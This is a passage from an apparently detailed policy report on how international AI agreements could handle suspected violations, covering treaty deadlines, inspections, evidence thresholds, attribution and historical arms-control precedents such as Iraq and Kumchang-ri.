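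Some governments have doubted that the notice rule is law. In 2001 a delegate told the UN General Assembly's legal committee that the duty to give notice and negotiate was "not recognized under international law", according to a United Nations record. If the delegate was right, a state can skip the notice without proving urgency. Sending notice is still safer, because it takes little effort and failing to send it gives the accused state an easy complaint.

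Urgency matters more under the Vienna Convention, where it could remove a three-month wait. A ten-day training run looks like a case of special urgency, but suspending the treaty early would not stop the run. It would mainly let the other parties begin catching up, which may take months if they need new buildings. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) recommends four months' notice for leaving an AI agreement, partly because the fastest frontier data centre so far took about that long to build. A three-month wait may therefore be tolerable for a party that must build before it can train, but it is far too long as a deadline for stopping a run.

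### Replacing the defaults

States can write a different procedure into their treaty, which then generally prevails over the default rules. Members of the World Trade Organization, for example, need its authorisation before they can suspend trade concessions in response to a violation. This protects the accused state from hasty penalties, but the injured state must wait for the authorisation.

An AI treaty could instead have the institution decide very quickly. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a council that would rule on suspected violations within hours or days, in the hope that parties would wait for its ruling before acting on their own. Drafters who remove the right to countermeasures should also decide what happens if the council can't reach a decision, because the injured state may otherwise have neither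 a ruling nor a lawful way to act.

None of these rules apply to a purely political promise. Article 2 of the Vienna Convention defines a treaty as a written agreement between states "governed by international law", and leaders can choose to make promises that international law does not govern. Breaking such a promise does not in itself justify countermeasures. If China failed to report an AI incident through its new channel with the US, the US could leave the dialogue or tighten its own chip controls where no treaty prevented it. But if the US responded by breaking a treaty commitment, it would be the first of the two to violate international law.

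*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that, even without a new treaty, human rights law and the principle of precaution already oblige states to regulate dangerous AI and to cooperate with other states on it. Human rights courts could test that argument, as they have tested claims about climate change. But a general duty to regulate sets no limit on training compute, so a government that relied on it to penalise a rival's training run would first have to persuade others that the run was unlawful.

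## What order and deadlines do draft AI agreements set?

The default rules let an injured state choose most of its own timing. Draft AI agreements can replace those rules with a fixed procedure, and the most detailed attempt is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Aaron Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, published it in November 2025. No government has adopted it.

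The draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Training the 400-billion-parameter example model would take 36 times the 10²⁴ limit. An Executive Council, with the United States and China as its first members, would make the main decisions, and a Coalition Technical Body would coordinate monitoring.

### From complaint to finding

Under Article XI, a party that suspects another of a violation sends it a complaint, with copies to the Executive Council and the Director-General. The suspected state must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and provide clarification within five days. It is unclear whether the five days run from the complaint or from the acknowledgement. The difference is at most 36 hours, but an accused government would probably dispute it.

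If the answer doesn't settle the matter, the complaining state may ask the Council for help. The Council can share what it knows, have the technical body collect documents, hold closed technical sessions, or recommend a solution. If it finds a violation, it can require extra monitoring or restrictions, make the violating state give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend Protective Actions (the draft's term for sabotage, seizure or force).

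Article X covers challenge inspections, which are short-notice inspections of a site that another party suspects. Any party with credible information can request one, and the Council can propose one after studying the parties' pooled intelligence. Article X does not require talks first, so a party with credible information could skip the five days.

Once the Council has approved the inspection by consensus, the host state has 24 hours to open the site. During that time, other parties may watch the site, and their officials may search people and vehicles leaving it. The officials would probably find a lorry full of chips but are much less likely to find a trained model, since a model with 400 billion parameters takes up about 800 gigabytes at a common level of precision and fits on a portable drive.

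The inspected state and the state that asked for the inspection must both approve the inspectors. Because this could cause delay, the technical body keeps lists of people approved in advance. Each country can receive at most 20 challenge inspections a year, unless the Council changes the limit. The draft already puts every declared cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents under continuous monitoring, so the parties would probably use most of the 20 on suspected secret sites.

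| Step | Who must act | Time limit in the MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint | Complaining state | No deadline |
| Acknowledgement | Suspected state | 36 hours |
| Clarification | Suspected state | 5 days |
| Request for the Council's help or an inspection | Complaining state | No deadline |
| Decision on whether to inspect | Executive Council | No deadline |
| Access to the site | Suspected state | 24 hours after the Council calls for an inspection |
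| Inspection and report | Inspectors | No deadline |
| Finding | Executive Council | No deadline |
| Measures against the violator | Executive Council | No deadline |
| End of those measures | Not specified | No deadline |
| Withdrawal from the agreement | State that wants to leave | 12 months' notice |

Every deadline within a case applies to the suspected state. If everyone else acted instantly, inspectors could arrive on day 6, or on day 1 if the complaining state skipped the talks. But the Council could then spend three months deciding what the inspectors had found without breaking any rule in Articles X or XI.

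The Council's ruling has no deadline. This is a serious gap, because Scher and colleagues are counting on speed to make parties wait for the ruling. A worried state would be waiting for an unknown period, and so would an innocent state that had answered every question on time. The EU AI Act does slightly better, with a two-week limit for deciding what to do about an expert alert.

Some accusations would apparently go straight to the Council's decision. If a government retaliates against a whistleblower, for example, the case goes directly to the draft's paragraph on findings and measures. This makes sense because questioning the government for five days could put the whistleblower in more danger.

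### Deadlines for the institution

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, another version of the text, comes from the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book on the dangers of superintelligence. It sets the same deadlines for the suspected state, but its Council is larger, with 15 members, and can approve a challenge inspection by majority vote.

This version also contains two rules that could reduce delays. When the Council considers changes to technical rules, such as the ceiling on training, it has 24 hours to seek consensus and must then vote. If a state reports a planned training run below the ceiling and gets no response within 30 days, it can treat the run as approved. The agency can extend the 30 days without limit, although the state can appeal against excessive delays. Neither rule clearly applies to a finding of violation, but drafters could adapt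 the first by requiring a vote within, say, 48 hours of the inspectors' report.

If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies sets routine deadlines as well. States have 120 days after the treaty takes effect to move their larger chip clusters into declared facilities and register them. They must update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving AI chips. Missing one of these deadlines is a violation that other states can establish without an inspection. Most such violations would be minor, but a few might be the first sign of something worse. Both versions send a late form and a hidden data centre through the same dispute article, and neither specifies how the parties should treat them differently.

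### Why five days instead of ten?

The dispute procedure borrows from Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which gives a member ten days to answer another member's questions about its compliance. Scher and colleagues halved this to five days because of "how quickly digital developments can propagate", and they think even that may be too long. They don't derive the number from the length of a training run or the time a government needs to prepare an answer, so it seems to be a rough guess.

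Another argument for a shorter deadline is that digital evidence is easier to destroy. Traces of a chemical weapon can remain in soil or equipment for weeks or longer, but an operator can delete the logs of a training run in minutes. However, a government may need to question a private company and check its records before it can answer accurately. If rushed, it may give a wrong answer in good faith and later appear to have lied. A short deadline for a first answer, with a right to correct it a few days later, might deal with both problems.

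### How the chemical weapons procedure works

A member of the Chemical Weapons Convention can question another member directly or through the convention's Executive Council. The Council must forward the questions within 24 hours, and the suspected state has ten days to reply. If the reply is inadequate, the questioner can ask for more information, and the Council can have a group of experts examine the matter. If doubts remain 60 days after the request to the Council, the questioner can ask for a special session of all the members.

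None of these steps has to come before a challenge inspection. A member can request one at any time, for any site on another member's territory, and the inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Council's members vote within 12 hours to stop it. Under the MIRI draft, by contrast, an inspection can't go ahead until the Council agrees.

The suspected state gets at least 12 hours' warning before the inspectors reach its border. It must let them inside the disputed area within 108 hours (four and a half days) of their arrival in the country. It can use this time to negotiate what they may see and to cover equipment that has nothing to do with chemical weapons. The 24 hours in the MIRI draft would leave far less time to hide a violation, but also less time to protect legitimate secrets, which could be a problem in a military data centre.

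If a violation seriously damages the convention's purpose, its members can recommend collective measures, including sanctions. They can also refer the gravest cases to the UN General Assembly and the Security Council. Scher and colleagues suggest that their own Council's recommendations could go to the same two bodies.

### Has anyone used it?

No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention requested a challenge inspection in the treaty's first 25 years. One common explanation is that an inspection that finds nothing embarrasses the accuser and appears to clear the accused, even if the weapons are somewhere else. The accuser may also have to reveal how it learned about the site. When reports of chemical attacks in Syria continued after Syria joined the convention, the convention's organisation investigated through a special fact-finding mission instead of a challenge inspection.

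The threat of an inspection may still have deterred some violations, though there is no good way to count them. But governments have avoided using challenge inspections even after agreeing to them, and AI drafters who copy the mechanism may find that whether anyone is willing to request an inspection matters much more than an annual limit of 20 per country.

Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have used its ten-day rule with mixed results. In March 2018, after a nerve-agent attack in the English city of Salisbury, Prime Minister Theresa May gave Russia until the end of the next day to explain itself. Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, objected that the convention allowed ten days to answer. Two days after May's demand, Britain announced that it would expel 23 Russian diplomats. Expelling diplomats is retorsion, an unfriendly but lawful act, so Britain did not need to complete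 the convention's procedure first.

In October 2021, 45 members used Article IX to question Russia about the poisoning of the opposition politician Alexei Navalny. Russia replied within the ten days, but the members said it had not answered their questions. The five-day limit in an AI agreement would have the same weakness, because a government could meet it without giving a useful reply. The next step therefore matters more than the length of the first deadline. In the MIRI draft, that step is a request to a Council, with no deadline.

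### Leaving takes a year

A state under suspicion might try to end the case by leaving the agreement. Article XV of the MIRI draft allows a state to withdraw if extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests, but only with 12 months' notice. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires 90 days, Finke proposes four months, and the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 requires a year.

The departing state must also show during the year that it will be unable to build dangerous AI afterwards. It must transfer its larger chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment to a place the Council approves, or make them permanently unusable. Scher and colleagues say this goes beyond what they could readily find in past treaties, but argue that without it the remaining parties would be more likely to use force against the country that left.

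A year is probably long enough to complete most cases, so an accused state could not escape a finding simply by announcing its departure. It might still refuse to dismantle its data centres, and would have strong reason to refuse if it was leaving to build a forbidden model. The other states would then face a second violation.

The MIRI researchers acknowledge that it is hard to design effective barriers to withdrawal. They left stronger options out of the draft, such as kill switches that would let the US and China shut down each other's chip clusters, or chips that stop working without regular approval from several countries. States could also put important data centres in third countries, which could confiscate them if the owner left the agreement. With these options, a state that left could immediately lose the use of its chips, but states would need a lot of trust to let a rival install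 a kill switch in their data centres.

### What does "call for sanctions" mean?

The draft is least precise about penalties. Article XI allows the Council to "call for sanctions" but does not specify which ones, who must impose them, or what the violator must do to have them lifted. The article on Protective Actions lists trade restrictions, frozen assets and visa bans as measures to try before force, but sets no order or minimum size for them.

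This is arguably too vague. After a finding of violation, the parties would have to negotiate the penalty among themselves while the violator carried on. Countries that trade heavily with the violator would have a reason to argue for a mild one. A state deciding whether to cheat would also struggle to predict the penalty, which weakens deterrence.

The usual argument for vague clauses is that they let the Council fit the penalty to the violation, so that a late register doesn't bring the same trade ban as a secret training run. Negotiators could keep some of that flexibility if they instead agreed on a minimum penalty for each type of violation and let the Council add to it.

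Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, review a proposal by Robert Trager and others that avoids much of this problem. An international organisation would certify whether each state enforces common AI standards. To keep its own certificate, a state would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified states. A violator that lost its certificate would therefore lose trade under rules that everyone had accepted in advance. The review also cites research which found that treaties work better when they concern trade or finance and contain enforcement mechanisms. This gives some support to specific penalties, although most of those treaties were not about a technology that governments consider vital to their security.

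### Other drafts leave more open

The other proposals focus on what to limit and how to check compliance. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) would ban AI systems above 10²⁴ FLOP, the same threshold as in the MIRI draft. States would report suspected development of highly dangerous AI to the UN Security Council and investigate credible threats. Two states that disagreed about the treaty would consult each other and try to settle the dispute by negotiation or other peaceful means.

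The draft puts referral near the beginning of a case, although it normally comes late, and sets out no steps between a report to the Security Council and a penalty. It leaves inspections and an enforcement agency to later negotiations. It requires every state to prepare and regularly test an emergency plan for stopping a training run before or immediately after it crosses the limit. This is useful because a government that has rehearsed a shutdown cannot easily claim that it needs months to arrange one. Withdrawing from the agreement takes six months.

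Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty under which a dangerous model would trigger action even if nobody had broken a rule. Developers above a compute threshold would submit to audits during training, at intervals approved by government AI safety institutes. If the institutes judged the risk unacceptable, states would have to ensure that development paused. A non-compliance case would begin when a state failed to impose the pause, but the proposal sets no steps or deadlines for dealing with that state.

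Starting a case may also be hard. Scholefield and colleagues note that an institute may have deep access only to models developed in its own country, so institutes would probably need to recognise each other's results. The institute best placed to report a danger could then belong to the government that would have to stop its own leading company. The proposal includes challenge inspections, which it suggests an international institution might carry out to reduce suspicion between states.

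Another approach is to build the deadline into the chips. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes a "Compute Pause Button" that works in a cycle of setting rules, enforcing them and verifying compliance. Some of the enforcement comes before any violation. One mechanism is a licence that lets a chip perform a fixed number of operations, after which the chip shuts down or slows severely until an authority renews the licence. The authority could refuse if, for example, someone had moved the chip to a prohibited country.

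Suppose each H100 had a licence for 10²¹ operations, about 30 days of work. A state with 10,000 of these chips would need three renewals to finish the 104-day run described earlier, and the authority could stop the run by refusing any of them. With 100,000 chips, each would perform only 3.6 × 10²⁰ operations, so the state could finish within the first licence. The authority would have to make licences smaller as clusters grew, so legitimate users would have to renew more often.

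When the parties cannot agree, a suspected run continues under the MIRI draft until somebody stops it, whereas a chip that needs a licence stops by itself without one. But the licensing technology is not yet secure enough to rely on. Al Ramiah and colleagues expect that firmware, a chip's basic software, could deliver licences fairly soon, though they warn that a well-funded opponent might tamper with it or forge a licence. More secure hardware would take several years to develop.

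| Text | Order of steps | Deadlines in a case |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Questions, then the Council, then all members; an inspection can come at any time | 10 days to answer; 108 hours to give access after inspectors arrive |
| Scher and colleagues | Complaint, clarification, Council, finding, measures; an inspection can come earlier | 36 hours, 5 days and 24 hours for the suspected state; none for the Council |
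| Miotti | Report to the Security Council, consultation and negotiation, in no fixed order | None |
| Scholefield and colleagues | Audit, judgement of risk, pause; no order for a state that refuses | None |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | Rules, enforcement and verification, in a repeating cycle | A chip's licence runs out after a fixed amount of computation |

Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that the development and release of frontier AI can be constrained in ways that allow verification, reporting and independent audits. These would supply the evidence for an enforcement case. An agreement also needs rules for what the parties do after one of them fails an audit, and most of the drafts contain little about that.

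In May 2025, two of the MIRI researchers collected about 400 open research questions in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025). They asked what a suitable emergency plan for governments would look like, and whether sabotaging another country's AI project would lead to further escalation. Both questions concern the escalation ladder, meaning which response should come first and what should follow if it fails. The draft agreement they published with two colleagues six months later sets a clear order and firm deadlines for the suspected state's first answers, but leaves open which penalties follow a finding and when.

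## How much evidence should be gathered before a penalty?

Even if a treaty set a deadline for every step, the body deciding a case would still have to judge how sure it must be before penalising a state. Waiting can make it surer, because the suspected state may give a convincing explanation or inspectors may find undeclared chips. Governments that doubted the accusation may also support it once they have seen the evidence. But waiting improves the decision only if new information could change it. A government that would impose the same penalty whatever the inspectors found has no reason to wait for them, except perhaps to win allies.

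Waiting served the United States well in a dispute over Kumchang-ri, a site in North Korea. In 1994 North Korea had agreed to freeze its plutonium programme in exchange for fuel oil and two power reactors. In August 1998 American newspapers reported that US intelligence agencies had spotted thousands of workers digging a huge underground complex there. The agencies suspected it would house a secret reactor or a plant for extracting plutonium. North Korea denied this and at first demanded $300 million for a visit. It let a US team in after months of talks, alongside a new American promise of food aid. The team arrived in May 1999, nine months after the reports, and found empty tunnels. The State Department concluded that the site contained no reactor or plutonium plant.

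The suspicion proved wrong, and if the US had acted on it in the autumn of 1998 by stopping the fuel oil, it would have given North Korea an excuse to restart its plutonium programme. The US had time to wait nine months because reactors take years to build. In the same time, a state with 10,000 H100s could complete two training runs of the size described earlier. Inspectors who found the tunnels empty had also cleared only one site, and in 2002 the US accused North Korea of running a secret uranium programme elsewhere.

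### How sure is sure enough?

Decision theory has a simple rule for choosing between two possible mistakes. Let p be the probability that the suspected state has broken its commitment, F the cost of penalising a compliant state, and M the cost of leaving a violation alone. If the parties penalise, their expected cost is (1 − p) × F. If they do nothing, it is p × M. Penalising is the better choice when p × M is larger than (1 − p) × F, which rearranges to

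p > F / (F + M)

Only the ratio of F to M matters, so the parties need only say how many times worse one mistake is than the other.

When violations are rare, most states that show a suspicious anomaly may be compliant, even if the anomaly is much more common among violators. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 5% of states in a given position are violating the agreement, so that 1,000 such cases include 50 violations and 950 compliant cases. An anomaly, such as an unexplained jump in a data centre's power use, appears in 90% of violations and 10% of compliant cases. That makes 45 violations and 95 compliant cases with the anomaly, so the probability of a violation given the anomaly is 45 out of 140, or about 32%.

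The parties then send inspectors, who detect 80% of violations and wrongly accuse 5% of compliant states. Of the 45 violators, the inspectors catch 36 and miss nine. Of the 95 compliant states, they wrongly accuse about five and clear about 90. A positive result therefore raises the probability of a violation to about 88% (36 out of 41), and a negative one lowers it to about 9% (9 out of 99).

| Evidence so far | Probability of a violation | If F:M is 1:4 (threshold 20%) | If F:M is 4:1 (threshold 80%) |
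|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | Do not penalise | Do not penalise |
| Anomaly | 32% | Penalise | Do not penalise yet |
| Anomaly and negative inspection | 9% | Do not penalise | Do not penalise |
| Anomaly and positive inspection | 88% | Penalise | Penalise |

A ratio of 1:4 might suit a mild, easily reversed penalty, such as suspending a technology-sharing programme, when the suspected model would be dangerous. A ratio of 4:1 might suit broad trade sanctions on a major power, which could destroy the agreement if the accusation were false. The same case can therefore have several thresholds, and the parties may reasonably start with a mild penalty at 32% while holding back the sanctions.

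M should include only the harm that a penalty could still prevent. Once the violator has a finished model and a hidden copy, a penalty prevents less harm, although it may deter others. M is then lower, so the parties need stronger evidence to justify the same penalty.

### When is an inspection worth the wait?

The threshold gives the better choice if the parties must decide immediately, but they may be able to inspect first. At 4:1, they would not penalise on the anomaly alone, so they lose nothing by waiting for the inspectors.

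If wrongly penalising a state counts as 1 unit of harm and leaving a violation unpenalised counts as 4, whether to inspect first depends on how long the inspection takes. Across the 140 cases with an anomaly, penalising every state immediately causes 95 units of harm. Inspecting first and penalising only the states that fail causes about 41, with 5 from wrongful penalties and 36 from nine missed violators. A quick inspection is clearly better, even though the anomaly alone would have justified a penalty.

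But some of the 36 violators that inspectors would catch may finish before the result arrives, and each of those adds 4 to the cost. If more than about 38% of them would finish in time, and an immediate penalty would have stopped them, the parties do better to act on the anomaly. (An interim measure that pauses the suspected run would change this sum.)

These calculations depend on numbers that nobody knows for AI. No binding limit on frontier training exists, so there is no record of how often states break one. Governments may also be tempted to reason from the worst case. *Trust, but P(verify)*, an essay by Panda and James McKeon (2026), warns AI negotiators against this habit, which nuclear planners have found hard to escape. Under the formula, a government that thinks a missed violation is 99 times worse than a false accusation would penalise a state once the probability of a violation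 reached 1%. In the example, it would penalise states at the starting probability of 5%, before they had done anything unusual, and would keep penalising them after a clean inspection.

### Where would the evidence come from?

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes six main sources of evidence about large-scale computing: security features inside chips, devices that read the data passing between chips, physical sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Inspectors can also check chip records and count chips on site. All of these could in principle reveal a violation, but several are not ready.

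| Source | What it could show | Ready to use? | Rough time to an answer, once in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip records and counts | Whether chips are missing, and how much training a site could do | Yes, with access to the site | Days to weeks |
| Interviews | Contradictions between what staff say | Yes | Days to weeks |
| Whistleblowers | That a secret project exists, and what it is for | Yes | Unpredictable |
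| National intelligence | Almost anything, if the agencies are lucky | Yes | Unpredictable |
| Power and other physical sensors | Whether chips did more work than their owner declared | No | Hours to days |
| Network taps | Whether the data passing between chips fits the declared work | No | Hours to days |
| Security features in chips | Which code and data the chips ran | Not reliably | Minutes to hours |

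The times are guesses because no inspectorate has used these methods in a real dispute, but the methods that could produce results fastest still need development. An agreement signed soon would therefore have to rely mostly on people and on counting chips, which are slower and less predictable.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, thought that inspectors could start visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras immediately if governments let them in, but expected most technical methods to need years of research. One of the more promising methods was a secure processor attached to each AI chip, which could compare the chip's memory with the work its owner had declared. They estimated that engineers could design and test one in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips.

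Each method has different technical problems. A power meter gives only a rough estimate of how much arithmetic a chip has done, so a small violation could fall within the margin of error. Network taps are of little use if the data is encrypted and the owner won't share the key, and the strongest versions require new hardware next to the chips. Security features inside the chips would reveal the most, but researchers working alone on small budgets have repeatedly broken similar features made by leading companies. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* estimates that replacing just four million H100s would cost $120 billion.

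People are a useful source of evidence because a large AI project needs many of them. OpenAI's paper on its GPT-4 model listed 287 contributors, and Google's paper on its first Gemini models listed 1,254. Anyone on such a project might report a violation or contradict a colleague in an interview. A government could reduce this risk by using a small, closely watched team, which may be enough as AI takes over more of the research.

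*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026), a catalogue of 28 possible methods, suggests paying whistleblowers and offering asylum to their families. The US Securities and Exchange Commission already gives informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. An AI agreement could do the same, but it would need another source of money for rewards when the exposed government refuses to pay its penalty.

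Evidence of violations will be much weaker for limits on research than for limits on large training runs. Scher cites a finding that developers needed fewer than eight H100-equivalents to produce about half the algorithmic innovations used in two well-known models. No known method could reliably find every cluster of that size, so a treaty body that waited for strong evidence of forbidden research might wait indefinitely.

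A violator will choose the route on which it is least likely to get caught, so even excellent inspections of declared data centres may still miss most violations if violators use hidden ones. When sources are combined, two signals may also have the same innocent cause. For example, a new cloud customer could increase both a site's power use and its lorry traffic, so a satellite image of the lorries would add little to the electricity record. An engineer's testimony about a violation would add more, because a new customer would not lead an engineer to report one.

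### Was it the company or the government?

Inspectors may prove that a forbidden training run took place and still not know who ordered it. The chips might belong to a cloud provider and the customer might be a private laboratory. The government might have encouraged them, or it might not have known about the run.

Under the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, a company's conduct counts as the state's if the company acted on the state's instructions or under its direction or control, or if the state later adopts the conduct as its own. The International Court of Justice set a demanding test for control in 1986. The United States had armed, trained and financed the Contra rebels in Nicaragua, but the court did not hold it responsible for all their violations, because it had not effectively controlled the operations in which the violations occurred. Subsidised chips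 and friendly officials would probably not be enough to show control of a company either. The parties would want evidence of who gave the orders and who received the finished model.

This uncertainty lowers the probability that the government itself broke a ban. If a positive inspection puts the chance of a forbidden run at 88%, and there is an even chance that the government was behind such a run, that probability is 44%. This is above the example's threshold for a mild penalty but well below its threshold for trade sanctions. The uncertainty would matter less if, as suggested earlier, the treaty obliged governments to prevent forbidden runs.

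*Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes using reporting duties to help determine whether a cloud provider or host government was complicit in a violation. Either should usually notice a violation on its own computers or territory before an international inspector does. If it reports the violation promptly, the customer or company it reports is probably to blame, but if it stays silent about something it could hardly have missed, it is probably complicit. A government could still report one of its own companies as a scapegoat once it expected to be caught, so a late report would be much weaker evidence of its innocence.

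### Why might an innocent state refuse inspectors?

A state that refuses inspection may not be cheating. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains that inspectors who can check that a military base holds no forbidden weapons may also learn how to attack it. In the paper's mathematical model of two rival states, monitoring must be intrusive enough to deter cheating, but must not reveal so much that the monitoring state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the agreement. If no level of monitoring meets both conditions, no inspection arrangement is acceptable to both states.

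Saddam Hussein's government in Iraq obstructed UN inspectors for years, although it had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996. It had other reasons to fear the inspectors. The United States was trying to help Iraqis overthrow Saddam, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. The office that had concealed the weapons programmes also ran Saddam's personal security, so anyone who investigated it thoroughly would learn how to reach him. Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq was hiding weapons.

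In November 2002 the UN Security Council gave Iraq a final opportunity to comply, and inspectors returned after almost four years away. They found missiles that exceeded the permitted range, but no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons and no sign of a revived nuclear programme. On 7 March 2003 the chief UN weapons inspector, Hans Blix, told the Council that the remaining work would take months. The inspectors left eleven days later, after about 16 weeks of inspections, and the US-led invasion began on 20 March. Investigators who searched the country after the invasion found no stockpiles either.

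F was enormous in Iraq's case because the penalty was a war. The threshold for evidence should therefore have been high, and waiting a few more months for inspections would have done little harm by comparison. Those inspections could have provided much better evidence about whether the weapons existed in 2003. They might not have ended the dispute, since Iraq planned to restart its programmes once sanctions ended, and Washington wanted to be sure about the future as well.

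American intelligence agencies had also made their estimate hard to change. According to Coe and Vaynman, the agencies' 2002 conclusion rested almost entirely on the presumption that Iraq was so good at concealment that a lack of direct evidence was to be expected. A government that expects to find no evidence whether the suspect is guilty or innocent cannot learn from an inspection that finds none. The accusing states should therefore say, before an inspection starts, which results would lower their suspicion.

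How much weight to give obstruction depends on how often compliant states would also obstruct inspectors. Suppose that 90% of violators would do so. If only 10% of compliant states would, obstruction raises the probability of a violation in the earlier example from 32% to about 81%. If 60% of compliant states would, because they have other secrets to protect, the probability rises only to about 42%. A treaty can avoid some of this guesswork by making obstruction itself a violation with a modest penalty, so that the parties could respond to it without claiming to know what was in the building.

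### Inspecting a data centre without learning its secrets

In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) applies Coe and Vaynman's argument to a hypothetical US-China agreement to declare large training runs in advance. The same cluster of chips may serve commercial customers, permitted research and military programmes. To check a declaration, inspectors might ask how many chips the cluster has, how they are connected and how busy they are. The answers could also reveal how quickly the country can mobilise its computing power and where its bottlenecks are.

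Better analysis worsens both problems, because software that is good at spotting a forbidden run is also good at extracting secrets from the same data. A state must also worry about what future AI systems could infer from records it hands over today. Daley expects a vicious circle in which a state that fears spying restricts access, other states become less certain and ask for more access, and the first state's fear grows.

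In the example, if restricted access reduced the inspectors' detection rate from 80% to 50%, a clean inspection would leave the probability of a violation at about 20% rather than 9%, and 20% is roughly the threshold for a mild penalty. A compliant state could admit inspectors, pass the inspection and still be close to a penalty, which would make it less willing to admit them next time.

Daley thinks the solution is to design monitoring that reveals only whether a state is complying, and to let the inspected state check what the inspectors took away. There is at least one precedent in arms control. For the 1987 treaty that banned intermediate-range nuclear missiles, the US devised a sensor for a Soviet missile factory that could show whether a missile leaving the gates was of a banned type without revealing the technical details of the permitted ones. It is an open question whether anyone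 can build an equivalent for a data centre that would withstand a determined government.

Even excellent instruments would leave some doubt, so somebody has to decide how much is acceptable. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, and the US wanted seven. Daley points out that both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty to tolerate, not findings from seismology. The treaty signed that year left out underground tests, the kind that needed the inspections. AI negotiators will face similar arguments over the smallest undeclared training run that inspectors must be able to detect, and with what probability. They would do better to settle the standard while no state is under suspicion, because once one is, each government will know which standard helps its side.

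### What if the parties wait for harm?

Waiting until somebody gets hurt is one way to be sure that a violation matters, and several AI rules come close to this. California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI, treats the unauthorised copying of a model's weights as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. The EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident also generally requires that harm has occurred.

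Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, wrote eight criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response and tested them on ten incidents, including a state-sponsored hacking campaign that used AI and an alleged plot to make ricin. Five incidents qualified for escalation, two for a lower-level alert and three for neither. The exercise showed that rules requiring confirmed harm miss cases in which a developer can see the dangerous event but not its consequences. For instance, a company may know that someone has stolen its model but never learn what the thief did with it.

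The researchers would escalate before harm occurs if there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and nobody can see both the danger and its effects. They borrow the idea from the World Health Organization, whose rules require governments to report even a single case of smallpox. A secret training run above an agreed limit could easily meet all three conditions.

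Rules that judged each incident separately also missed harm that built up over many small ones. The treaty equivalent might be a state that repeatedly files incomplete chip records. Each gap could be an honest mistake, but a dozen gaps involving the same data centre would be hard to explain that way.

Ten incidents are a small sample, and Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that other assessors might have classified them differently. Their criteria are also for deciding who should be told about an incident, not whether a state has broken a treaty. A false alarm does far less harm than a false accusation, so F in the formula is small and the threshold for raising an alert should be low. The same evidence might justify calling in inspectors on the first day but be far too weak to justify sanctions.

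## What can a violator gain while the others wait?

While the other parties collect evidence, a guilty state keeps working. A breakout is a dash to a forbidden capability, meant to succeed before others can respond. Whether it succeeds depends on how long the violator needs to finish and how long the others take to stop it. Their total delay is a sum:

total delay = detection + consultation + decision + effect

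Detection runs from the start of the violation until somebody first notices a sign of it. Consultation lasts until the parties stop waiting for an explanation. The decision includes any inspection and the finding. Effect is the time a penalty then takes to stop the violator, or to hurt it enough that it chooses to stop. Cutting the power to a data centre takes effect in seconds, while trade sanctions may take years.

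The parties can prevent a breakout only if their total delay is shorter than the time the breakout takes; otherwise, they can only punish it. A day saved at any stage helps equally, so negotiators who cut the time for an answer from ten days to five gain little if the first sign of a violation takes three months to appear.

### How nuclear inspectors set their clock

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. It estimates a "conversion time", the time a state would need to turn diverted material into the metal parts of a bomb. It uses this estimate to plan how quickly inspectors must be able to detect a diversion. The table compares the agency's current estimates with its 2005 detection goals.

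| Diverted material | Conversion time | Detection goal (2005) |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in fresh compounds, such as oxides | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in used reactor fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The conversion times are deliberately pessimistic. The IAEA assumes that the state has already built its workshops, practised on substitute materials and finished the rest of the bomb. An AI inspectorate could likewise assume that a violator already has its chips, data and tested code, so that only the training run remains.

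In *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, Cochran (2005) checked the shortest estimate for making bomb parts, 7–10 days, against the Hiroshima bomb. The estimate looked reasonable, since American scientists had made that bomb's last uranium parts in nine days or less. Cochran could not see why the matching detection goal was a whole month, because a state could have its bomb parts three weeks before anyone was due to notice. Yet even a month was too short for the agency's staff to write a report, its board to inform the UN Security Council, and diplomats to apply pressure. The IAEA's goals covered only detection and left no time for these three steps.

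### How long would a forbidden run take?

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the MIRI draft, contains the figures for a similar calculation. It leaves clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored, partly because 16 of them would need about two years to reach the draft's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP. If the work divides perfectly among the chips, the time falls in proportion to their number:

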